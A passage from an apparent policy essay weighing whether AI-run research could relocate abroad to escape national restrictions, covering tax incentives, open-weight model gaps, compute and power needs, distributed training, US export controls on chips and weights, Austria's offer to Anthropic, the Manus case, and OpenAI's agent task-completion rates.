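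The response could also be abrupt. Faivre and Cen note that a small change in tax can cause a large change in behaviour when a company faces a threshold decision, such as whether to relocate. Suppose moving a training run abroad would cost $10 million. A company that compared only this cost with the tax on the run would stay if the tax were $9 million and leave if it were $11 million.

Some of this mobility involves only legal ownership. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, write that multinational companies avoid tax by transferring ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The employees and computers can stay where they are. A company could not escape a limit on research this way if the experiments still ran in the country that forbade them.

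Taxes could also shift AI work abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports an argument by Dave Friedman, a critic of such taxes, that a tax on domestic AI providers is in effect a subsidy for foreign inference. Customers would buy from cheaper foreign companies, even if no domestic company left.

Irwin and colleagues respond by proposing a tax on the use of AI. It would be a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, so it would depend on where the customer is and not on where the model runs. Faivre and Cen also consider consumption harder to relocate. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prefer taxing final use to taxing computing for a different reason. They argue that taxes on computing would discourage investment in AI infrastructure, and they do not rely on a prediction that companies would leave.

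This solution does not directly apply to a limit on AI-run research. Research is an input to a later product, and Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, want to exempt such intermediate uses from the tax. The closest equivalent would be to ban domestic sales of models produced by restricted research, wherever the research took place. A company could then move its experiments abroad, but it could not sell the resulting models at home.

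None of these writers measured how many AI companies moved in response to a tax. They show that companies would have a motive to move and that some of their activities are mobile, which is weaker evidence than the records of actual moves by scientists. Still, a tax leaves the research legal, so a company may prefer to pay it and stay, which it could not do under a ban.

### Open-weight models and displacement

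A restriction could push AI-run research abroad even if no company copied its files there, because capable open-weight models are already available around the world. Gomes argues that one country is unlikely to contain these models, since anyone can copy them across borders. Restrictions may drive users to foreign providers and unmonitored computers. Gomes is writing about limits on access to models, but the same models could serve as research agents.

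A foreign group could start with open models that are not far behind the best models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337 on an index that combines several tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

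The gap depends partly on when one measures it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the weights had not changed. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The group would not necessarily have to own chips either. According to Willison, seven providers were offering K3 within hours of the release of its weights, most of them for $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the output of the thousand agents in the estimate above would cost $150,000 a day, and input tokens and experiments would add to that. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially.

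Three months may understate the disadvantage. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, even unintentionally, so private tests may better indicate how it would handle new research problems. The figures may have changed with newer models, but the difference is a reason to distrust a small gap on public tests.

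Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For research, the comparison with those models matters most, because a company can use its best agents for research before it sells them. If it used a model internally for three months before release, a foreign group three months behind the public version would be six months behind the company.

The gap between open and closed models could also widen. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could gain an advantage by training their models continuously on user feedback. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not receive those improvements.

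It is also uncertain whether open models would keep improving if the leading American companies slowed down. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* in the Chinese business magazine 财经. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. If Moonshot depends heavily on it, an American restriction would slow Moonshot too, because it would have fewer new models to learn from.

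The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes this dependence on American models. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own technical innovations, and K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is evidence that Moonshot can make progress with less access to American models. But the defences may have been incomplete, and K3.1 Pro could still have benefited from anything Moonshot had learned from those models earlier.

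## The view that its computers tie AI-run research down

Automation could also make a laboratory harder to move. A scientist who moves from San Francisco to Toronto can think just as well there, but an AI agent that replaces the scientist can run only where there are chips. The agent may also start many more experiments, which need chips too. The leading companies keep their chips in very large data centers that can't be moved. A company facing a ban might send its model weights to Canada in an afternoon but find too few computers there to continue its work.

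*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supplies the main premise of this argument. The paper is about how governments could use compute to oversee and steer AI, so the claim about relocation is an inference from its account.

### Why chips are easier to control than files

Sastry and colleagues count three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, which people combine to produce a trained model. Chips differ from data, algorithms and trained models in four ways:

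- Outsiders can detect them. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one data centre, which draws a lot of power.
- Their owner can keep other people from using them, which is much harder with files.
- Inspectors can measure how much computing power someone has.
- Few companies can make them. A small number of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

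The small number of chip manufacturers matters most to a company that wants to move. It could recruit engineers in many countries, but it would have to wait for new chips along with every other buyer.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, biases them towards finding compute important. They also point out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as had been available before. If agents could make similar discoveries, a foreign site with few chips might still do valuable work.

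At present, though, extra labour without extra chips seems to achieve little. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. One reason is that progress also depends on compute for experiments. A relocated laboratory with plenty of agents and few chips would reach this limit sooner.

### How much compute a company would have to replace

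According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in the United States, whose computers could draw an estimated 946 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 750,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A leading company uses more computing power than one such site can supply. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, twice the power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing power of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic had that of 1.19 million, although Anthropic's figure could be anywhere from 840,000 to 1.7 million.

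Most of the world's compute is in the United States, the country a company would be leaving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of compute has gone there since 2022, and 10% to China. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If the same shares apply, all other countries together have about 3.6 million, which other customers are already using. Matching OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would take nearly half of them.

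OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they could leave without selling or abandoning any buildings. But they would have few chips to take with them, and would need to rent computers abroad or wait for somebody to build them.

A very large data centre takes one to two years to build, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), but getting power to it can take much longer. The paper reports that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build, and that buyers of gas turbines wait years for critical parts. Data centres in Northern Virginia, which has about 13% of the world's operating capacity, wait five to seven years for a grid connection, and some in the United Kingdom reportedly wait more than ten.

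Meanwhile the leaders' sites keep growing. If the computing capacity of the largest site continued to double every seven months, a copy of Colossus 2 started abroad today would have about a third of the largest site's capacity when it opened a year later, or a tenth if construction took two years.

Better hardware offsets some of this disadvantage. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, the same computing capacity could run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A foreign site full of new chips could run more agents than its size suggests. Training runs depend more on raw computing speed, so they would gain less.

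### What a laboratory uses its compute for

A company that moved its research abroad to escape a limit on it could keep serving customers from its computers at home, so it would not have to replace all its compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, mostly to serve customers, and $5 billion on compute for research and development. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about equally between these two uses.

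Only a small part of the research budget pays for the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year covered | 2024 | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
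| Research and development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models the company never releases. Because chips stand idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the chips' operations than of the money spent.

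The figures do not separate out the compute used by research agents, and they mostly predate the rapid growth in the agents' use. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that growth by what the researchers' usage would cost at public prices.

A company that relocated would take its experiment records with it, so it would not have to pay for the same discoveries twice. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could also reproduce a leader's results for a fraction of the original cost. That makes it cheaper to displace the leader. But to improve on its existing models, the relocated company would have to run new experiments, and experiments make up much of the cost of research.

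### Which work needs a single site

During a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections that each group of chips has calculated for the model's weights. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so companies usually put the chips for a training run in one place.

Inference needs much less communication than training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's input and output text, but not the gradients for a large training run. They suggest imposing such limits so that countries can check that a data centre is not secretly training a large model. Because of this difference, a relocated company could run its agents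 at many small sites.

Distance matters little to most research agents, because no customer is waiting for an immediate answer. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, calculate the total delay of a task as follows:

Total delay = user's connection to the service + (number of exchanges × network delay per exchange) + waiting time + computing time

If an agent in Norway controlled an experiment in Virginia, about 6,000 kilometres away, a message and its reply would take about 72 milliseconds under Qu and colleagues' assumptions about fibre-optic cables. A thousand exchanges would add about 72 seconds, which hardly matters in a job that lasts a day.

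Luo and Yang identify other obstacles. If a company moves an unfinished task, the agent may lose its temporary store of calculations about the text it has already read (its cache) and have to repeat them. Moving large amounts of data costs money, the law may forbid it, and the distant site may have no spare chips. Their simulation uses stylised scenarios, so it does not show how much inference companies could move in practice.

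A company can run many small experiments at separate sites, but some results appear only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that could do only the smaller run might discard the design.

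Davidson asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware, and thinks this problem would probably slow it only a little. The problem would be worse for a laboratory that had lost most of its chips, because it could no longer run the large tests.

### Training across distant sites

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that advances in distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. If so, a company could combine spare capacity in several countries instead of finding one huge site abroad.

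Companies have since begun to spread training across distant sites. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents in late 2024. In 2025 it used scattered machines for the reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion. Both models are far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2,800 billion parameters. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was connecting data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so that they could train a model together.

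Prime Intellect's models were far smaller than the leading ones, and Microsoft controls its sites and the network between them, so neither example shows that a company could train a leading model on whatever chips it can rent in several countries. But a wealthy company might be able to connect a few medium-sized foreign sites as Microsoft did.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than other training. In this later stage, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Most of the work is inference, as Denain and Wu note, so distant sites can make the attempts and send the results to a central site that updates the weights. The central site must then send the new weights back, but this takes less than half an hour on a fast line for a file the size of K3's.

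### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A single training run may need much less compute than the size of Colossus 2 suggests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says this figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

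Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and the run lasts 100 days:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹¹ chip-seconds

10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.16 million chip-days

1.16 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 11,600 chips

OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 11,600 chips would draw 13 megawatts. The run would take 28 million chip-hours and cost about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price for an H100.

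This is optimistic, because an H100 peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. Denain and Wu assume that companies achieve only 15–35% of the peak in the main stage of training, and less in reinforcement learning. A newer chip could perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, but it would draw more power and cost more to rent. If both power and rent were double the H100's, the run would need 25 megawatts and cost about $110 million. The table shows what the run would require with H100s.

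| Assumption | Chips for 100 days | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, at an H100's power and price | 11,600 | 13 MW | $56 million |
| H100s at 35% of their peak | 33,000 | 37 MW | $160 million |
| H100s at 15% of their peak | 78,000 | 86 MW | $370 million |

Even in the last row, the run would use less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2. The estimates are also broadly consistent with Anthropic's account of an earlier model. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

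Such a run could fit in a modest foreign data centre, which weakens the claim that computers tie the research down. It also weakens Sastry and colleagues' point about detection, since a site that small is much harder to notice than Colossus 2. backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

But Kaplan was describing most of the models, and the most capable may have used more. In reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would require about 500,000 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed, and 550 megawatts, for 100 days. Few if any sites outside the United States could supply this much.

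### Why one run is not a research programme

The calculation also leaves out the experiments before a final run and the agents that carry them out. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 60 runs of 10²⁶ operations at $160 million each.

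Some of the money went to serving customers. If Anthropic used half its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, it had about 600,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of that year. They would draw about 650 megawatts, more than two-thirds as much as Colossus 2. The estimate is rough because Anthropic may divide its compute differently. By late 2026, it also had far more compute.

How much its computers tie a company down therefore depends on how much of its research it wants to move. Anthropic would need hundreds of megawatts abroad to keep up with its competitors, but it might need very little power to continue one forbidden project. Its agents' experiment on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000, and a company could rent that much compute in many countries. A ban on a narrow line of research would be easier to escape by relocating than a general limit on automated research.

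### New capacity can go elsewhere

The world's compute is growing so quickly that the location of existing buildings matters less each year. If capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Li found, about 60% of the compute at the end of that year was new. A company that put all its additional compute abroad for a year could have more there than at home, without moving any existing chips.

Companies already have a reason to build data centres elsewhere, because power is scarce where they now build. Qu and colleagues modelled the effect of putting new data centres where power, water, land and fibre connections were most favourable, and sending computing work there. They estimate that without this change, 10–15% of the world's data centre capacity would face connection delays in 2030, even if countries expanded their local energy systems. Choosing better locations could bring more than 95% of the delayed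 capacity into operation.

The United States would lose the most capacity. In the scenario where demand grows slowly, 45% of the capacity that moves leaves the United States. Canada receives 47% because of its hydropower, cold climate and cheap land, and Norway receives 18%. Moving lowers the construction cost to $9.60 per watt, compared with $17.70 for staying in the original location and generating power on site. At the lower price, a 650-megawatt site would cost about $6.2 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

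That price excludes the chips. A company would still have to buy them and, if they came from a country with export controls, get permission to ship them. The model also shows where data centres would be cheapest, which may not be where companies will build them. Good sites run short when many companies want them. With fast growth in demand, Canada's share falls to 29%, and much of Europe's relocated capacity goes to the Middle East.

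Still, a company that had built data centers in Canada or Norway only because it needed power could move its research there if the United States later restricted that work. A company that waited for the restriction before building would have to rent chips for the next year or two.

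## The view that governments would stop an AI laboratory from leaving

A company that had built data centres in Canada or Norway would still need the US government to let it move there. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Woodruff (2026) argues that the government could easily stop the move and probably would. Woodruff imagines a leading company that wants to leave because of democratic backsliding, political pressure or restrictive regulation, including rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

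### What the company would have to take with it

To escape the American government's influence completely, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. If it kept renting computers from American cloud companies, the government could enforce its restrictions through those companies.

Chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations. The president can change what these cover without Congress, and a company that moves its own chips abroad is exporting them even if nobody buys them. Money falls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by freezing assets and blocking transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Woodruff expects officials to interpret "threat" broadly enough to include advanced AI leaving American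 control. A relocating company would almost certainly need some transactions with foreigners, so IEEPA could apply even if it left its chips behind. People who break either law can go to prison.

Woodruff accepts that individual staff could probably leave with their private money. But hundreds or thousands of people could not leave secretly, and any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped the company move would risk prosecution too. A leading company would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often carry them in batches of a few thousand.

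The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. Woodruff thinks it would lose its lead unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would lose its American investors and every international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, so even paying salaries would be hard. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, and the government could press them to refuse the company's orders. The employees probably would not remember enough to make up for the weights and code they had left behind.

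Woodruff's argument ends with a prediction that the US government would stop a leading AI company from leaving. Such a departure would be as shocking as the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration held a similar view. Stopping a company from leaving is also easier than nationalising it, because nationalisation would require Congress to act. Moving to an allied country might not protect the company, since the United States has threatened allies to make them enforce its chip controls against China.

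The argument is convincing for a whole company but weaker for a single project. A training run of 10²⁶ operations might need only 11,600 chips, which is about four smugglers' batches.

### Whether export controls cover weights

Woodruff writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. One reader objected that the United States does not currently restrict the export of weights, which is largely right about the permanent rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration added certain model weights to the list of controlled technologies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind this change, and formally removed the weights from the list in November 2026.

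The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Anthropic received such a letter on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

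The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026).

Lawyers questioned the order, mainly because it covered remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who prompts a model gets an answer but never sees the weights. Earlier Commerce Department guidance suggests that this is not an export. Sending the weights to a foreign data centre is much more clearly an export. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, and the letter to Anthropic expressly covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case against a company that was physically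 leaving than it had in June.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the US government less certain power over model weights. Woodruff's essay cites the law as a way to block transfers of intellectual property, but it omits an exception noted in the Harvard Law Review. The president may not use IEEPA to control "informational materials", which arguably include AI models. A company that sued over the June order has already made this argument.

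The export regulations have a similar exception for software that is already widely available. A company could try to use this exception by publishing its model's weights. Gomes observes that enforcement becomes impractical once the weights are public. The company would keep its access to the model, but every competitor would gain access too.

### A headquarters abroad and computers at home

The same reader suggested that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. This would change its legal domicile but would not help it escape a limit on research, because its experiments would still run in the United States.

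Incorporating abroad could subject a company to more restrictions. The June order applied to foreign nationals, under a definition that includes companies incorporated outside the United States. If a company reincorporated in Ireland and the government issued a similar order, the company might need a licence to use its own weights in Virginia. Under the November 2026 rule on overseas computing, it could also lose an exemption that lets companies with American headquarters receive advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries without a licence.

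The reader's other point, which is harder to answer, is that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where companies install new ones. A company could gradually put most of its new computers abroad and leave once it no longer needed the old ones. Woodruff replies that even a gradual departure would probably provoke a substantial backlash. But a data centre in Norway looks the same whether the company built it for cheap power or as a refuge, so officials would have to object before they knew its purpose. A Biden administration rule, no longer in force, avoided this problem by requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States.

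### Austria's offer to Anthropic

Some readers doubted that a company would have anywhere to go. One argued that only the United States, China and the European Union are rich and independent enough to host one, and that smaller countries depend on one of the three. The reader gave the example of Canada, which trades so much with the United States that it could hardly resist American pressure. Woodruff suggested in reply that a country such as Saudi Arabia might be suitable if the company could find financing, and that a laboratory with nearly human-level AI might make Canada more independent. The reader answered that the American government would seize such a system before it could leave.

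The June order prompted one European government to propose Europe as a destination. The European Commission's first response was cautious, saying that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

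Austria went further when Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen proposing "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). The phrase could equally mean a European branch or a new headquarters. Pröll promised legal certainty, market access and capital. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he did not explain how the EU could carry out the proposal and expected people to doubt it was possible.

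The letter became public on June 28, two days before the government lifted the restrictions that were the immediate reason for the proposal. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026), a German-language report, called the proposal's chances slim. Anthropic remained an American company, and there is no public sign that the proposal led it to move any staff, computers or part of its legal structure to Europe.

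An opinion article in The Recursive argues that Europe would be an insecure refuge even for a company that wanted to move there. American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market, and private investment in AI is nearly ten times as high in the United States as in the EU. A company in Vienna would still depend on American chips, cloud services and capital, and the American government would need to cut off only one of these to stop it.

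### What chip sales abroad show

Another objection is that the United States has often put commercial interests ahead of restricting technology. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, and American chips are going into large data centres in the Middle East. A government that permits these sales might also let an AI company leave.

Woodruff gives three reasons to expect a tougher response to a departure:

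- Chip sales earn profits for American companies and support American jobs and tax revenue, while a departing company takes some of these away.
- The government can defend the sales by saying that they make other countries rely on American technology. It has no such argument for letting a headquarters leave.
- It can stop selling chips later, but it would struggle to make a company come back.

The first two reasons are persuasive. The third partly undermines Woodruff's conclusion, because a relocated company would need new chips as well. If the government can cut off the company's chip supply later, it has less need to stop the company from leaving now.

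People already move between countries with little resistance. Mistral, a French AI company whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, has hired staff from American laboratories and bought American chips. Woodruff thinks a mass departure would be more likely to provoke the government than a few people leaving at a time. Woodruff also thinks the departing staff would still lack the weights, money and chips to keep a lead.

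### Holding people and holding property

Liberal states can rarely forbid a scientist to emigrate. For example, the US government could not lawfully keep the stem cell scientist Roger Pedersen in San Francisco just because his skills were valuable. International human rights law recognises a right to leave any country. There is no similar right to export a machine or a file, and governments routinely require export licences for both.

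This changes how human-staffed and AI-run laboratories compare, although Woodruff does not compare them. As agents take over the research, more of the know-how is in files instead of people's heads, and a government may lawfully stop both the files and the extra chips the agents need from leaving.

| What would leave | Can the US government forbid it? | How hard would it be to evade? |
|---|---|---|
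| Staff | Rarely | They can leave openly |
| Chips | Yes, through export controls | Very hard for millions of chips, easier for a few thousand |
| Money | Yes, through emergency powers | Hard, because most large banks need access to the United States |
| Weights and code | Probably, through export controls | Easy to copy, but hard to use openly |

Automation may therefore make relocation easier to carry out but also easier to prohibit. Scientists in the stem cell case were free to leave, but most preferred to stay. A company could move its AI agents anywhere in an afternoon, but only if the law allowed it or the move went undetected.

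Controls on files can also affect people. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The June order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California, who were still free to emigrate but could not use the company's best models at work. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on weights would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign talent. A measure meant to keep research at home could also drive some researchers to foreign laboratories where they could use the best available models. The Dutch survey of animal researchers suggests that foreigners would be the most willing to go.

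### Detecting a copied file

A government's power to forbid the export of weights is less useful if it cannot detect the export. Removing chips from a data centre leaves empty racks, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Someone could carry the copy out on a portable drive or send it over a fast connection among heavy ordinary traffic.

Woodruff argues that the government would probably notice if a laboratory copied its model's weights abroad, because a highly capable model that appeared there without a long training run would look suspicious. This would reveal the copy only after it had left, and only if outsiders could see how capable the model was. A laboratory that used the weights solely for its own research could keep them private. It might also have a plausible explanation for the model, since even a modest foreign data centre could train some capable models.

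A government could find a company that moved abroad much more easily than it could find a copied file. The company's executives are public figures, its employees and investors would know about the move, and prosecutors could act later even if they missed the transfer itself. The threat of prison should therefore deter executives who have homes, families and shares in the United States. It would have less effect on a foreign spy or an employee who never intended to return.

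A government might also act too late. If a company sent its weights to a foreign site while this was legal, the government would know where they were but might find it hard to get them back. It could order the American parent company to stop using them and block the transfer of later versions, but the copy already abroad might be enough for a narrow project.

Controls on one company's files also do little about displacement. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three. Chinese companies released capable open models around the time of the June order. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop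 advanced AI from spreading. They may be right about this and Woodruff may be right about relocation, because a government can keep Anthropic in California without preventing a Beijing laboratory from doing similar research.

Open models also limit what a departing team would lose. Researchers who left without any files could download the best open model. They would lose their lead, as Woodruff says, but they could continue the research if they found enough chips.

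### Threats to leave

Companies have threatened to leave when bargaining over regulation, and Woodruff thinks the threat should now carry little weight. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the bloc's planned AI law. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. He had threatened to withdraw a service from customers, which would not have moved a laboratory, and OpenAI did not move people, computers or its legal domicile out of the EU.

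Anthropic did not move its headquarters either after warning that energy shortages might force American developers overseas. Stability AI moved its computing out of Britain but kept its base there. No British, European or American authority had to stop a company from leaving in these cases. They show that threats to leave are easy to make, but they are poor evidence of how a government would respond to a real departure.

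### Manus

The Chinese government responded to the relocation of one AI company, Butterfly Effect, which makes Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and turned Manus into a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

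China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus's move to Singapore followed a $75 million investment round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and let the company avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. Manus was not escaping a Chinese limit on research. It moved its legal domicile and operations, but many of its Chinese staff lost their jobs instead of moving. Reports of the relocation describe offices, staff and incorporation, but don't mention a transfer of computers.

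Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In spring 2026 the Chinese government blocked the deal on national security grounds and ordered Meta to undo it, although both companies were based outside China by then. Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, while Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some data created since the sale. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls this a rare reversal of a major international technology deal.

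The Manus case supports Woodruff's claim that a new legal domicile does not put a company beyond its former government's reach. But China acted only after an American company had bought Manus, months after the move to Singapore, and its reported order reversed the sale but not the move. A government that reacted as late to an AI-run laboratory might regain control of the company only after copies of its model weights had left the country.

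## How many people automated AI research still needs

When Manus moved from China to Singapore, many of its Chinese staff lost their jobs instead of moving with the company. An AI company trying to escape a restriction could also leave most of its researchers behind, but only if its agents could replace them. The view that AI-run research could relocate easily assumes that agents can already do this or soon will.

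OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of how much research their agents do. These measures track tasks rather than jobs, so they give only a rough idea of how small a laboratory's staff could become.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still do poorly. OpenAI estimated how often agents complete tasks assigned by researchers without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

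Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks of three hours each. At October's rate of 46%, the agents finish four or five of them and save about 14 hours of work. The researcher still has to find out which ones failed and fix them. The rate excludes tasks that researchers chose not to delegate. They delegated a different mix of tasks in October than in March, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

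Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software. A laboratory that moved to a site with different chips would have to adapt its inference software, which would create more of the coding work that agents usually fail at. Monitoring needs people too, since agents fail at about a fifth of those tasks and an unnoticed fault could ruin a training run that costs $160 million.

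OpenAI's researchers also doubt the agents' judgement. In interviews, they complained of "AI slop" and said that the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

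### What the agents cost per researcher

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 45.6 hours per researcher per day, equal to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. At the busiest point of the day, more than two-thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once.

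A relocated laboratory with 300 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI a day would spend $180 million on it over 250 working days. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. AI agents would therefore be a small expense for a company that could afford the experiments they run.

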